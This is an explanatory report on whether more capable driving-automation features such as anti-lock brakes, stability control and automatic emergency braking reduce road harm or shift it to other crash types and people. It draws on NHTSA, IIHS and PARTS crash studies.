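# Do more capable driving systems reduce harm or move it elsewhere, and what does the record say about general AI?

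## Levels of driving automation and how a change in harm is measured

Driving automation is the use of sensors and software to do part or all of the work of driving a road vehicle. It grew out of electronic aids such as anti-lock brakes and stability control. Carmakers later added emergency braking, cruise control that follows the car ahead and steering that holds a lane, and taxis now run in a few American cities with nobody at the wheel. Each addition increased the car's capability, meaning the range of tasks and conditions a system can handle unaided. These additions may have reduced harm, or they may have moved it to other types of crash, other people or other roads. Which of these happened matters outside transport too, because many people assume that more capable AI systems in general are safer, and few other machines have such a long record of injuries to check that assumption against.

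Motor vehicle crashes killed 36,500 people and injured 4.5 million in the United States in 2019, according to *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023).

There are plausible reasons why a more capable car might crash less, and others why it might crash more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, describes several. IIHS (2024) linked adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a chosen speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, to longer following distances and fewer lane changes. Steering that keeps the car centered could in theory stop it from ever drifting off the road. But the same systems can bore drivers and give them a false sense of security, so that they stop paying attention when they still have to supervise the car.

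### Who watches the road

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The wording below follows *Levels of Automation*, from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Step | What the system does | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoidance features (Level 0) | Warn, brake or steer briefly when danger arises | The driver, always |
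| Driver assistance (Level 1) | Controls either speed or steering continuously | The driver, always |
| Partial automation (Level 2) | Controls both speed and steering continuously | The driver, always |
| Conditional automation (Level 3) | Does all the driving in some conditions | The system, with a driver ready to take over on request |
| Driverless operation (Level 4) | Does all the driving inside stated areas and conditions | The system |
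| Full automation (Level 5) | Does all the driving everywhere | The system |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision ahead is imminent. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes AEB and stability control from "driving automation" because they act only for a moment and don't change the driver's job. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) on its own is Level 1. Adding lane centering makes it Level 2, the partial automation that carmakers now sell widely. The driver's duty at Level 2 is easy to misread because the car may steer itself around a long bend, yet the person in the seat is still the driver, "even if your feet are off the pedals", according to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022).

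Between Level 2 and Level 4, the system takes over the job of watching the road. At Level 3, a person may look away but must resume driving when the system alerts them. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Level 3 cars are very rare and that no Level 5 car exists. So in practice the evidence comes from crash avoidance features, partial automation and driverless taxis.

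Two details of the scale matter for reading crash figures. First, the level applies to the feature engaged at the time, so a car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later. Second, the levels describe who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it. A Level 2 system can be excellent or poor, and people can use an excellent one badly. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while using adaptive cruise control. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

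Engineers also design every system for certain operating conditions, which include the roads, speeds, weather and places where it will be used. With partial automation, the driver usually decides whether the conditions are right. A driverless car has no driver to decide this, so the car itself must avoid leaving its operating conditions, and must respond acceptably if, for example, sudden heavy rain puts it outside them anyway (Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*).

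### Harm as a sum over situations

A single crash rate hides too much to settle whether harm has moved. It helps to divide driving into kinds of situation, such as following another car on a motorway or turning across a crosswalk at night, and to add up the harm from each:

**H = Σ (Eᵢ × rᵢ × sᵢ)**

Here *E* is exposure, the opportunity for harm in situation *i*, usually measured in miles driven or years insured. The crash rate *r* is the number of crashes per unit of exposure, and *s* is severity, the average harm per crash. Road safety researchers have long divided harm this way. Nilsson's thesis at Lund University, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, describes road harm by exposure, risk and consequence, and Connected Automated Driving's *Traffic safety*, a guideline for assessing automated vehicles, uses the same three factors.

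The measured change in harm can depend on the unit used for severity. Most crashes are minor, and a count of deaths leaves them out. Harms of different severity can be put on one scale by assigning them dollar values. Blincoe and colleagues valued each death at $11.3 million and each critically injured survivor at $6.0 million, with lost quality of life making up most of both figures.

A new capability can change any term of the sum. In a hypothetical town, cars cause 100 injury crashes a year, all equally severe. In 80 of them one car rear-ends another, and in the other 20 a car hits a pedestrian.

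| Invented case | Rear-end | Pedestrian | Total | Pedestrian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new feature | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Harm falls | 40 | 20 | 60 | 33% |
| Harm stays level | 80 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Harm moves | 40 | 35 | 75 | 47% |
| Harm grows through use | 96 | 24 | 120 | 20% |

In the row where harm falls, the feature halves rear-end crashes and leaves pedestrian crashes at 20. The pedestrian share rises from 20% to 33% only because the total shrank. Harm moves when the feature causes the amount of one kind of harm to rise while another kind falls. The row with 35 pedestrian crashes meets that test if the feature caused the extra 15. If pedestrian crashes were rising anyway, perhaps because vehicles were larger or more people were walking at night, the feature did not move the harm. The right comparison is with the same year without the feature, which nobody can observe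 directly, so researchers have to estimate it from similar cars that lack the feature.

Harm can move elsewhere even as the total falls, as it does in the table. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If there were 100 deaths at the start, 15 of them pedestrians, the total would fall to 50, but 15 more pedestrians would die. Koopman and Widen argue that a net figure cannot make such a system acceptable by itself, and that safety should mean meeting a set of constraints, some of which protect particular groups. Whether or not one agrees, their example is a good reason to report the parts of the total separately.

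If the total number of crashes doesn't change, the feature may have no effect, or it may prevent some crashes while drivers offset the benefit by driving faster or following more closely, which researchers call risk compensation.

Growth through use is the easiest outcome to miss, because total harm can rise while the crash rate per mile falls. In the bottom row of the table, the rate falls by a fifth and driving rises by half, so harm is 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times the original. That increase in driving is invented, but there is some evidence for smaller ones. *Partially automated vehicles increase VMT* (SSTI, 2022) reports a University of Texas at Austin study that tried to account for the fact that people who drive a lot are also more likely to buy driver-assistance features. The study still found that backup cameras and ACC led people to drive about 1,200 more miles a year, or 10%, and that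 adding automatic braking brought the increase to 19%. If driving rises by a fraction *g*, the crash rate has to fall by *g*/(1 + *g*) to keep total harm the same, which is 16% for a 19% increase.

This calculation uses the same risk for the extra miles as for the old ones, which may be wrong. A survey analysis from UC ITS, the University of California's transport research institute, matched users of Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, with similar drivers and estimated that Autopilot led them to drive 4,884 extra miles a year. Among the Autopilot users, 36% reported taking more long-distance trips, which probably added miles on motorways, where crashes are less frequent than in cities. The estimate also relies on drivers' own reports.

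A driving system can be used in new places as well as for more miles. When the maker of a motorway-only system opens it to city streets, total harm also includes any harm the system causes there, where it must handle crosswalks and cyclists for the first time. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis exactly as safe as human drivers would still raise deaths if they drew riders from buses and trains, since mass transit is far safer than driving.

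### What claims, police reports and company figures leave out

Insurance claims are the largest source of data. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organization of IIHS, collects them from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. HLDI compares claim frequency, how often insured vehicles produce a claim, between cars with and without a feature. It also tracks claim severity, the average cost of a claim, which can rise even when a feature lowers the total cost. If a car model has eight claims of $2,000 and two of $20,000, the average is $5,600. A feature that prevents four of the $2,000 claims raises the average to $8,000 but cuts the total from $56,000 to $48,000.

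IIHS explains that HLDI's insurance claims data do not show whether a system was on at the time of the crash or what kind of road the car was on. This matters little for AEB, which most drivers leave on all the time, but a good deal for partial automation, which most drivers switch on only occasionally. If a tenth of a model's claims came from trips with the system on, and the system prevented three in ten of those, total claims would fall by only 3%. An effect that small could be hard to distinguish from differences in who buys the option, and a harmful effect of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

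Police reports give more detail about the crash, including its type and the road. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which NHTSA and carmakers pool data, uses these reports. The carmakers list which features each vehicle had when it left the factory, NHTSA supplies police-reported crashes from 15 states, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, links and analyzes the two datasets. The second PARTS study, released in January 2025, drew on about 98 million vehicles and 21.1 million crashes, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. The federal government pays all of the partnership's costs, but decisions require the consent of every participant, so any one carmaker can block a line of research.

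PARTS has been adding data on parts of the harm sum that earlier work lacked. Its *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment* used individual vehicles' mileage to control for exposure, and its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looks at performance across drivers, roads and environmental conditions. But the January 2025 study, like the insurance data, recorded whether a vehicle had a feature and not whether the feature was on, a weakness MITRE acknowledged.

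The bigger gap comes from crashes that are not reported to police. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2019* counts 6,756,000 police-reported crashes that year. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that there were 14.2 million in total, so more than half went unreported, including about 60% of crashes with property damage only and 32% of those with injuries. The unreported injury crashes tend to be minor or moderate, and unreported crashes of all kinds account for only 19% of the economic cost. The gap may roughly cancel out in a comparison between two groups of ordinary drivers, but not when one side reports nearly everything, as driverless taxi companies do. If human drivers crash four times per million miles and report two of those crashes, while a robotaxi fleet crashes three times over the same distance and reports all three, the fleet has 25% fewer crashes but appears to have 50% more. Researchers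 therefore have to clean driverless crash reports before comparing them with human ones.

Manufacturers hold the best data, since many of their cars send back a record of what the system was doing. They choose what to publish from it and which human crash rate to use as a benchmark, and that choice of benchmark can greatly affect the result. If people crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in cities, and drive the same distance on each, their average is 2.5 crashes per million miles. A system used only on motorways, with 1.5 crashes per million miles, would then have a crash rate 40% lower than the human average but 50% higher than that of people driving on motorways. Both figures are correct, but only the second compares the system with people on the same roads. A fair benchmark also has to match the place, the threshold for what counts as a crash and, ideally,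 the age of the vehicles. Companies can do this work carefully and openly. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, built human benchmarks from police-reported crashes in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023). Such benchmarks are used to help judge Waymo's own record.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has also required companies to report crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers crashes in which a Level 2 or higher system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company must report within five days if anyone died or went to a hospital, if an air bag deployed, or if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For systems at Level 3 and above, the five-day rule also covers any crash in which a vehicle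 had to be towed, and the company must send monthly reports of many lesser collisions, including any with more than $1,000 of expected damage.

Because the thresholds differ, raw counts from the order are a poor guide to relative danger. NHTSA's renewal notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), projected about 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 and 5,425 for the higher levels, although Level 2 systems are on millions of cars and driverless fleets are far smaller. Reports also depend on what a company knows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to report them. Consumer Reports, the product-testing nonprofit, complained in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* that the 2025 revision did little about underreporting.

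NHTSA designed the order as an early warning of defects, which it can follow with an investigation or a recall. Another federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates selected crashes in depth and issues recommendations but cannot regulate. Neither job requires a crash rate, and the order does not require companies to report the miles they drive. NHTSA declined to add mileage in 2026, saying this would change the program's focus and add to its burden. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, but other robotaxi companies do not, so outsiders cannot work out how often those companies' vehicles crash, as IIHS points out.

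## Anti-lock brakes and stability control: two early features with opposite results

Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control have a much longer crash record than any driverless fleet. NHTSA could evaluate them without data from the cars' computers because carmakers added each feature to existing models, which let researchers compare crashes of cars of the same model built just before and just after the change. The two systems share much of their hardware, but anti-lock brakes barely changed the number of fatal crashes, while stability control cut it sharply.

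### How the two systems work

A driver who brakes hard in an emergency often locks the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second while the driver presses the pedal. This keeps the wheels turning, so the driver can steer while braking.

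ABS stops a car sooner on some surfaces and later on others. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) summarizes NHTSA track tests in which ABS made stops 5% shorter on dry concrete and 14% shorter on wet pavement. Stops on gravel were 28% longer, because ABS keeps the wheels from locking and piling up stones that would help slow the car. ABS was excellent at keeping vehicles straight. In 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel ABS working, none began to rotate.

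Electronic stability control (ESC) can act even if the driver does not brake. Its sensors track wheel speed, steering angle, rotation and sideways acceleration, and a computer compares the course the driver is steering with the car's actual movement. When the two diverge, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power, and it can do so before the driver notices any danger. If the tail swings out in a left-hand bend, for example, braking the right front wheel pulls the nose back to the right.

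### Anti-lock brakes: fewer collisions, more cars off the road

Kahane and Dang studied crashes from 1995 to 2007. For passenger cars, they took 60 models in which the share of cars with ABS had jumped or dropped from one model year to the next. They had no mileage for these cars, so they measured exposure by counting crashes that ABS could hardly have influenced, such as those in which another vehicle hit the car while it was standing still. If *a* is the number of crashes of some type and *c* the number of these control crashes, the effect is:

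**Change = (a₁ / c₁) ÷ (a₀ / c₀) − 1**

The subscript 1 stands for cars with the feature and 0 for cars without it. Kahane and Dang also adjusted the fatal crash counts for the effect of air bags, which reached many models at about the same time as ABS. Without that adjustment, ABS would have looked better than it was.

| Passenger cars with ABS | Fatal crashes, all roads | Fatal crashes, wet or icy roads | All crashes, all roads |
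|---|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | +1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% |
| Side impact with a fixed object (part of the row above) | +30% | +85% | +20% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% |
| At-fault collision with another vehicle | −4% | −12% | −17% |

The 1% fall in fatal crashes is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as is the 1% rise for light trucks (pickups, SUVs and vans). The 9% rise in cars running off the road and the 13% fall in pedestrian, cyclist and animal crashes are both statistically significant. The 8% rise in the last column for pedestrian, cyclist and animal crashes comes mostly from collisions with animals.

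The case counts show how these effects canceled out. Compared with what it would have had if fatal crashes had kept pace with the control crashes, the group of cars that mostly had ABS had about 350 more run-off-road crashes, about 190 fewer crashes with pedestrians, cyclists or animals, and about 210 fewer at-fault collisions with other vehicles. Smaller categories make up the rest of the difference, in a total of about 14,500 crashes.

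If ABS caused these changes, it moved harm from collisions to cars running off the road. The best evidence that ABS was the cause comes from General Motors. Run-off-road crashes in its models rose when it made ABS standard in the early 1990s, and fell again when it dropped ABS from several models after 2000. A change in the cars' image or buyers would be unlikely to cause both the rise and the fall.

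The harm also moved between people. Kahane and Dang cite an IIHS study of crashes from 1993 to 1995 in which cars with ABS were more often involved in crashes that killed their own occupants, and less often in crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in cars without ABS. In *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, Evans, a researcher at General Motors, compared seven of the company's 1991 models, which had no ABS, with the 1992 versions, which did. On wet roads the cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, probably because a car that stops sooner leaves the next driver less room. The 30% figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. If the increase is real, it also makes Kahane and Dang's results slightly too favorable to ABS, because their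 control crashes include cars hit from behind.

ABS looks much more beneficial when all crashes are counted than when only deaths are. Total crashes fell by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks, and at-fault collisions between vehicles on wet or icy roads fell by more than a third for both. Kahane and Dang roughly estimated that the damage and minor injuries avoided were worth $6.0 to $7.6 billion a year, while fitting ABS to every new vehicle cost $6.5 billion. On those figures, ABS about paid for itself without saving any lives.

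### Stability control: large falls and no visible shift

*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) used the same method for ESC. Cars without ESC had 353 fatal rollovers and 1,437 control crashes, while cars with it had 98 and 986. The rate of fatal rollovers per control crash was 60% lower in cars with ESC.

| Fatal crashes with ESC | Cars | Light trucks |
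|---|---|---|
| Rollovers | −60% | −74% |
| Other single-vehicle crashes | −31% | −45% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | −16% | −16% |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | −6% (not significant) | +11% (not significant) |

The pedestrian figures are the only ones that could reflect a shift in harm. The rise for cars and light trucks together is 4.7%, which is also not significant. Most of these pedestrians were on the road when a car still under control hit them, so ESC had little to correct.

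The estimates changed as more data came in. NHTSA had estimated that ESC reduced fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those with pedestrians and cyclists, by 55% for cars and 50% for light trucks. Kahane's update revised those figures to 37.8% and 55.9%, respectively. Early ESC was concentrated in luxury cars and expensive SUVs, and Kahane thought one of the older results for cars was implausibly high, probably because of a lack of data. The main finding also applies beyond fatal crashes. Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used police-reported crashes of every severity from 2013 to 2015 and found that ESC cut the risk of a single-vehicle rollover by 47.7%.

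ESC also more than offset the harm associated with ABS. In its 2007 evaluation, NHTSA found that ESC reduced fatal run-off-road crashes by 36% in cars, compared with the same models with ABS alone. Kahane and Dang multiplied the two effects (1.09 × 0.64 = 0.70), which gives 30% fewer such crashes than in a car with neither system. Every ESC system includes ABS, so the federal rule requiring ESC on new cars and light trucks from September 2011 in practice required ABS too.

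### Did drivers use up the benefit?

The failure of ABS to reduce deaths became a standard example in the debate over risk compensation. Such compensation can partly or completely cancel the benefit of a safety measure, according to *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes among taxi drivers* (1997). The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger version called risk homeostasis, in which people accept a certain level of risk and adjust their driving to return to it. Under this theory, a better brake cannot reduce crashes in the long run because it doesn't change the level of risk that people accept.

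Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested this prediction on taxi drivers in Munich. They assigned drivers at random to taxis with and without ABS, so cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected crash data from 1981 to 1983, then studied acceleration, driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six ways drivers compensated. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how much ABS would protect them in certain conditions.

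The taxis with ABS crashed about as often as the others, and if anything slightly more often per mile, as Wilde's theory predicts. But the two groups had different types of crashes, and as Evans reads the study, the crashes that ABS seemed to cause were less severe than those it prevented. If so, ABS reduced total harm without reducing the number of crashes. The American pattern was the reverse, with fewer crashes but no fewer fatal ones. The difference may be that city taxis had few chances to leave the road at high speed.

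Evidence on whether ABS changes how people drive is mixed. Evans cites track tests in which drivers with ABS chose higher speeds, and a study of 213 Norwegian taxis in which those with ABS followed the vehicle ahead more closely. Oregon owners of the 1992 cars had 18% more speeding convictions, relative to other offenses, than owners of the 1991 cars, but Evans warned that the age of the cars could explain this. NHTSA compared speeds at several roadside sites and found no significant difference between drivers with and without ABS, though those with ABS were slightly faster at each site. A small effect therefore remains possible, and it could matter for rollovers, which depend heavily on speed.

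Another explanation for the extra run-off-road crashes is that many early owners did not know how to use ABS. They may have pumped the pedal, as drivers do with ordinary brakes, or let go when it began to shake. In data from 1989 to 1993, NHTSA found 28% more fatal run-off-road crashes in cars with ABS. In 1995 the agency, carmakers and insurers began teaching drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer", and the increase with ABS over the following years was 9%. Poor technique therefore probably explains a good part of the early harm. It is a less convincing explanation for the harm that remained for more than a decade, although Kahane and Dang point out that ABS activates so rarely that drivers get little practice.

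Another possibility is that ABS made panic steering more dangerous. When a frightened driver brakes hard and jerks the wheel, a car with locked wheels slides straight ahead, while one with ABS turns and may leave the road. On a wet surface, even moderate steering can start a skid because braking already uses much of the tires' grip. Such skids would explain why the largest rise was in side impacts with fixed objects, since a car that hits a tree sideways was probably already sliding.

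Many light trucks first had ABS on the rear wheels only, which helps prevent a spin but does not let the driver steer under hard braking. Kahane and Dang found no rise in fatal run-off-road crashes with this version, but run-off-road crashes generally increased when the trucks later received four-wheel ABS. This favors the explanation that drivers steered off the road while braking over the idea that they became reckless because they knew they had anti-lock brakes. The comparison is imperfect because rear-wheel ABS made most stops longer, so drivers had less improvement in braking to take advantage of. NHTSA's driving simulator and on-road studies also found little evidence of drivers steering off the road in this way, and Kahane and Dang concluded that they had no convincing explanation for the rise.

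Stability control is evidence against the stronger theory. If drivers always returned to the same level of risk, they would also have offset the benefit of ESC by taking bends faster until rollovers were as common as before. Instead, rollovers fell by about half or more. The crash estimates already include the effect of any change in behavior, so drivers may have compensated a little, but they clearly did not cancel the gain.

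The weaker theory is easier to defend. Evans argues that drivers are likely to change their behavior when a technical improvement noticeably changes how the car performs or handles. Evans reports driving faster on a narrow, slushy road because the car had ABS, and many acquaintances said they sometimes did the same. Drivers have less opportunity to exploit ESC in everyday driving because it activates only when the car is starting to lose control, and Kahane notes that they often don't notice when it does.

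But ABS is also idle most of the time, so drivers' beliefs about it may matter more than what they feel. Many wrongly thought its main purpose was to shorten stops, which could encourage them to follow too closely. Such beliefs can also be useful. Kahane and Dang suggest that drivers who trusted ABS braked harder when a pedestrian appeared, which might explain the fall in pedestrian deaths. Partial automation works continuously, so drivers feel far more of what it does, and the main worry is inattention.

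ABS also depends more on the driver's skill in an emergency than ESC does. It preserves the ability to steer, but the driver must still steer well, while ESC corrects the skid automatically. Because ESC is both harder to notice and less dependent on skill, its success alone cannot show which difference matters more. The results for rear-wheel ABS suggest that dependence on the driver's steering was at least part of the problem.

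## Automatic emergency braking: a large reduction with known gaps

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) can stop a car whose driver has not noticed any danger, whereas stability control corrects the course of a driver who is already steering. Researchers have measured AEB's effect in successive generations of cars, which provides a fairly direct test of whether a more capable version of the same feature prevents more harm.

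### From sensor to brake

Cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) detect a vehicle or person ahead. Software then estimates how soon the car would hit it, which engineers call the time to collision:

**Time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed**

If a car doing 60 mph is 150 feet behind another doing 30 mph, the gap closes at 44 feet per second and the time to collision is 3.4 seconds. Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview, explains that in such a case the system usually warns the driver and primes the brakes, and that most systems brake on their own if the driver does not respond.

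Automatic braking can reduce damage even when the car can't stop in time. In 2013 IIHS drove a Mercedes into the back of a stationary Chevrolet at 25 mph, then repeated the crash at 12 mph, because the Mercedes's AEB had cut the impact speed by 13 mph in track tests. Damage came to about $28,000 at 25 mph and $5,700 at 12 mph.

Avoiding a crash by braking is much harder at high speed. With hard braking on a dry road (0.8 *g*), a car doing 25 mph can stop for a stationary obstacle if the brakes come on 26 feet away, 0.7 seconds before it would hit. At 62 mph, the brakes must come on 160 feet away, 1.8 seconds before it would hit. The sensors must therefore recognize the obstacle from six times as far away, when an attentive driver may still be planning to steer around it. A system that brakes early enough to avoid every crash at that speed will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

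Part of the reduction comes from the warning. Mueller cites a 2017 IIHS study in which warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 27%, while warnings combined with automatic braking cut them by half. Every car with AEB in the larger studies below also had a warning system, so those studies measure the combined effect.

### Half as many rear-end crashes

MITRE's January 2025 PARTS study, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, covers 98 million vehicles and is the largest yet of driver assistance features. It reports that automatic emergency braking (AEB) cut front-to-rear crashes by about half, with the reduction growing from 46% for 2015–17 models to 52% for 2021–23 models. Cars whose AEB could also detect pedestrians had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles.

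A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), used the same vehicles and police reports from 16 states to find out whether injuries fell too. It compared cars with and without AEB by the control-crash method NHTSA used for anti-lock brakes. The control crashes were those in which another vehicle rear-ended the car. The analysts also adjusted for the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, light, speed limit, vehicle type and other factors.

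The control crashes were the same for every level of injury. They are a proxy for how much people drove, so there was no reason to limit them to serious crashes when studying serious injuries. The injury categories come from police at the scene, not hospitals.

| Reduction in front-to-rear crashes with AEB | 2015–17 models | 2021–23 models | All 2015–23 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 45.5% | 51.6% | 49.1% |
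| Moderate or worse injury | 49.1% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 36.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |

AEB can turn an injury crash into a crash without injuries, which may explain why the reduction is larger in the second row than in the first. The study cannot separate those cases from crashes that AEB prevented altogether. The reduction in the third row is smaller, perhaps because the worst crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. There were too few deaths to estimate an effect on fatal crashes alone.

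Fatal or serious crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were nearly as common in the study as fatal or serious rear-end crashes, but AEB reduced them much less. About 583,000 cars in the study ran into the vehicle ahead, and 5,744 of those crashes killed or seriously injured someone. Only about 17,000 cars hit and injured a pedestrian or cyclist, but 5,491 of those crashes were fatal or serious. AEB cut fatal or serious crashes by 42% in the first group and by 10% in the second, where the margin of error ran from 1.5% to 17.8%.

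Other studies found larger benefits for pedestrians. Mueller cites a 2022 IIHS study that found a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, and also cites a 35% reduction in likely pedestrian claims for Subaru's system. The reason for the difference is unclear, but some of the comparison cars in the PARTS study had ordinary AEB, which might have prevented a few pedestrian crashes too and so made pedestrian detection look less effective.

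### What changed between generations

For every 100 front-to-rear crashes that cars without AEB would have had, cars with 2015–17 systems had about 54 and cars with 2021–23 systems had about 48, or 11% fewer. By the same calculation, cars with the newer systems had 18% fewer crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

It is harder to say what the engineers improved, because PARTS did not know whether a car's system used radar as well as a camera, how its maker had tuned it, or at what speeds it worked. Its report suggests better technology, wider use of the more capable systems, and better calibration and integration as possible explanations, but PARTS did not test any of them.

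The comparison between generations also depends on an extrapolated trend. By 2020 few new cars lacked AEB, so the analysts had almost nothing to compare the newest cars with. They measured how the crash record of cars without AEB had changed between the 2015 and 2019 models, extended that trend to 2023, and subtracted it from the apparent benefit. If newer cars improved faster than that for other reasons, the study overstates the benefit of AEB. The gain is statistically significant for all crashes but not for fatal and serious crashes. For moderate or worse injuries, the report calls the gain significant in one place and not significant in another.

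Track tests provide some of the missing detail about capability. IIHS began testing AEB against other vehicles in 2013, pedestrians in 2019 and pedestrians at night in 2022. In 2024 it added a harder test with higher speeds, a motorcycle target and a semitrailer. Mueller reports that systems have become better at detecting pedestrians in the dark since the night tests began, and that cars with better-rated systems show larger reductions in insurance claims. The second finding links capability, as measured on the track, to harm, as measured by claims, although buyers of the better systems may also drive differently.

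A study of 2015–23 Mazdas by HLDI, the insurers' data institute, also found that updated versions of the features produced better results, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports 13% fewer property damage claims with AEB alone, and up to 39% fewer with a bundle that added pedestrian detection, lane departure prevention, automatic braking in reverse and other features. Most of that difference could come from the added features rather than from better AEB. The 13% is much lower than the PARTS figure because property damage claims cover many types of crash besides rear-end ones.

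Overall, there is good evidence that newer AEB prevents more crashes, and weaker evidence about which improvements were responsible.

### Darkness, speed and motorcycles

PARTS found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes less in the dark, in bad weather and on wet or icy roads. The benefit was also smaller for older drivers, full-size pickups and fleet vehicles. PARTS found no clear difference between day and night in AEB's effect on pedestrian crashes, but it had too few cases to rule one out. In preliminary government tests of 2025 models, AEB still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

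Harm did not fall as much in these cases, so crashes at night or at high speed will make up a larger share of those that remain. But none of these results shows that AEB made such crashes more common. Drivers who trusted AEB too much at night could in principle cause a rise, though AEB activates so rarely that, as with stability control, most drivers have little chance to build habits around it.

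Motorcycles are a larger gap, at least for work vehicles. In October 2026, IIHS (2026) published its first crash avoidance ratings for seven cargo vans and four heavy-duty pickups, using the same tests as for cars. In the vehicle-to-vehicle test, which includes a motorcycle target, it rated the Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 good, the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 acceptable, two other models marginal and seven poor. Several systems neither warned the driver nor slowed the vehicle in most of the motorcycle trials. The semitrailer part of the test checks only for a driver warning, so a good score does not show that a vehicle would brake for a semitrailer.

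The pedestrian results were better, with two good ratings, three acceptable, four marginal and two poor. Some vehicles had more trouble with a child in daylight than with an adult at night. IIHS suspects the tall front ends are the cause, since the sensors sit near the rearview mirror and can lose sight of a child close to the hood. In some trials the system detected the child dummy at a distance and then lost it as the vehicle approached. The poor and marginal systems also failed to slow enough in most of the night trials.

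Two of the poor-rated vans, the Chevrolet Express and the GMC Savana, had no AEB. Their ratings show the danger of going without it, while the other poor ratings reflect weak systems. In 2024, crashes involving light vans and medium or heavy vehicles killed 6,215 people in the United States, 16% of all road deaths. Better AEB on these vehicles might reduce this harm.

### Braking for nothing and hits from behind

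Unlike the gaps above, false braking could cause new crashes. A car that brakes hard for a shadow may surprise the driver behind.

One large federal investigation into sudden slowing concerned a function other than AEB. NHTSA opened it in February 2022, covering about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported its closure on July 2, 2026. In its closing record, *ODI Resume* (2026), dated June 29, NHTSA says the complaints involved adaptive cruise control, including its use within Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driving system. The agency describes the alleged defect as "separate and distinct" from AEB and says it did not occur when those functions were off.

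Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. After removing duplicates, NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents from complaints it had received and Tesla's records, and identified no collisions. Some of the data fitted the timing of Tesla's mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

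Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not mean there was no defect. The result is reassuring about moderate loss of speed under cruise control, but less informative about false AEB activations, which could brake much harder and give the driver behind less time to react.

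Correct braking could also cause more cars to be struck from behind, as Evans found for anti-lock brakes on wet roads. The PARTS study cannot test this because it uses these crashes as its control, which assumes that neither false nor correct AEB activations affect them. If AEB does increase them, the study overstates the benefit of AEB.

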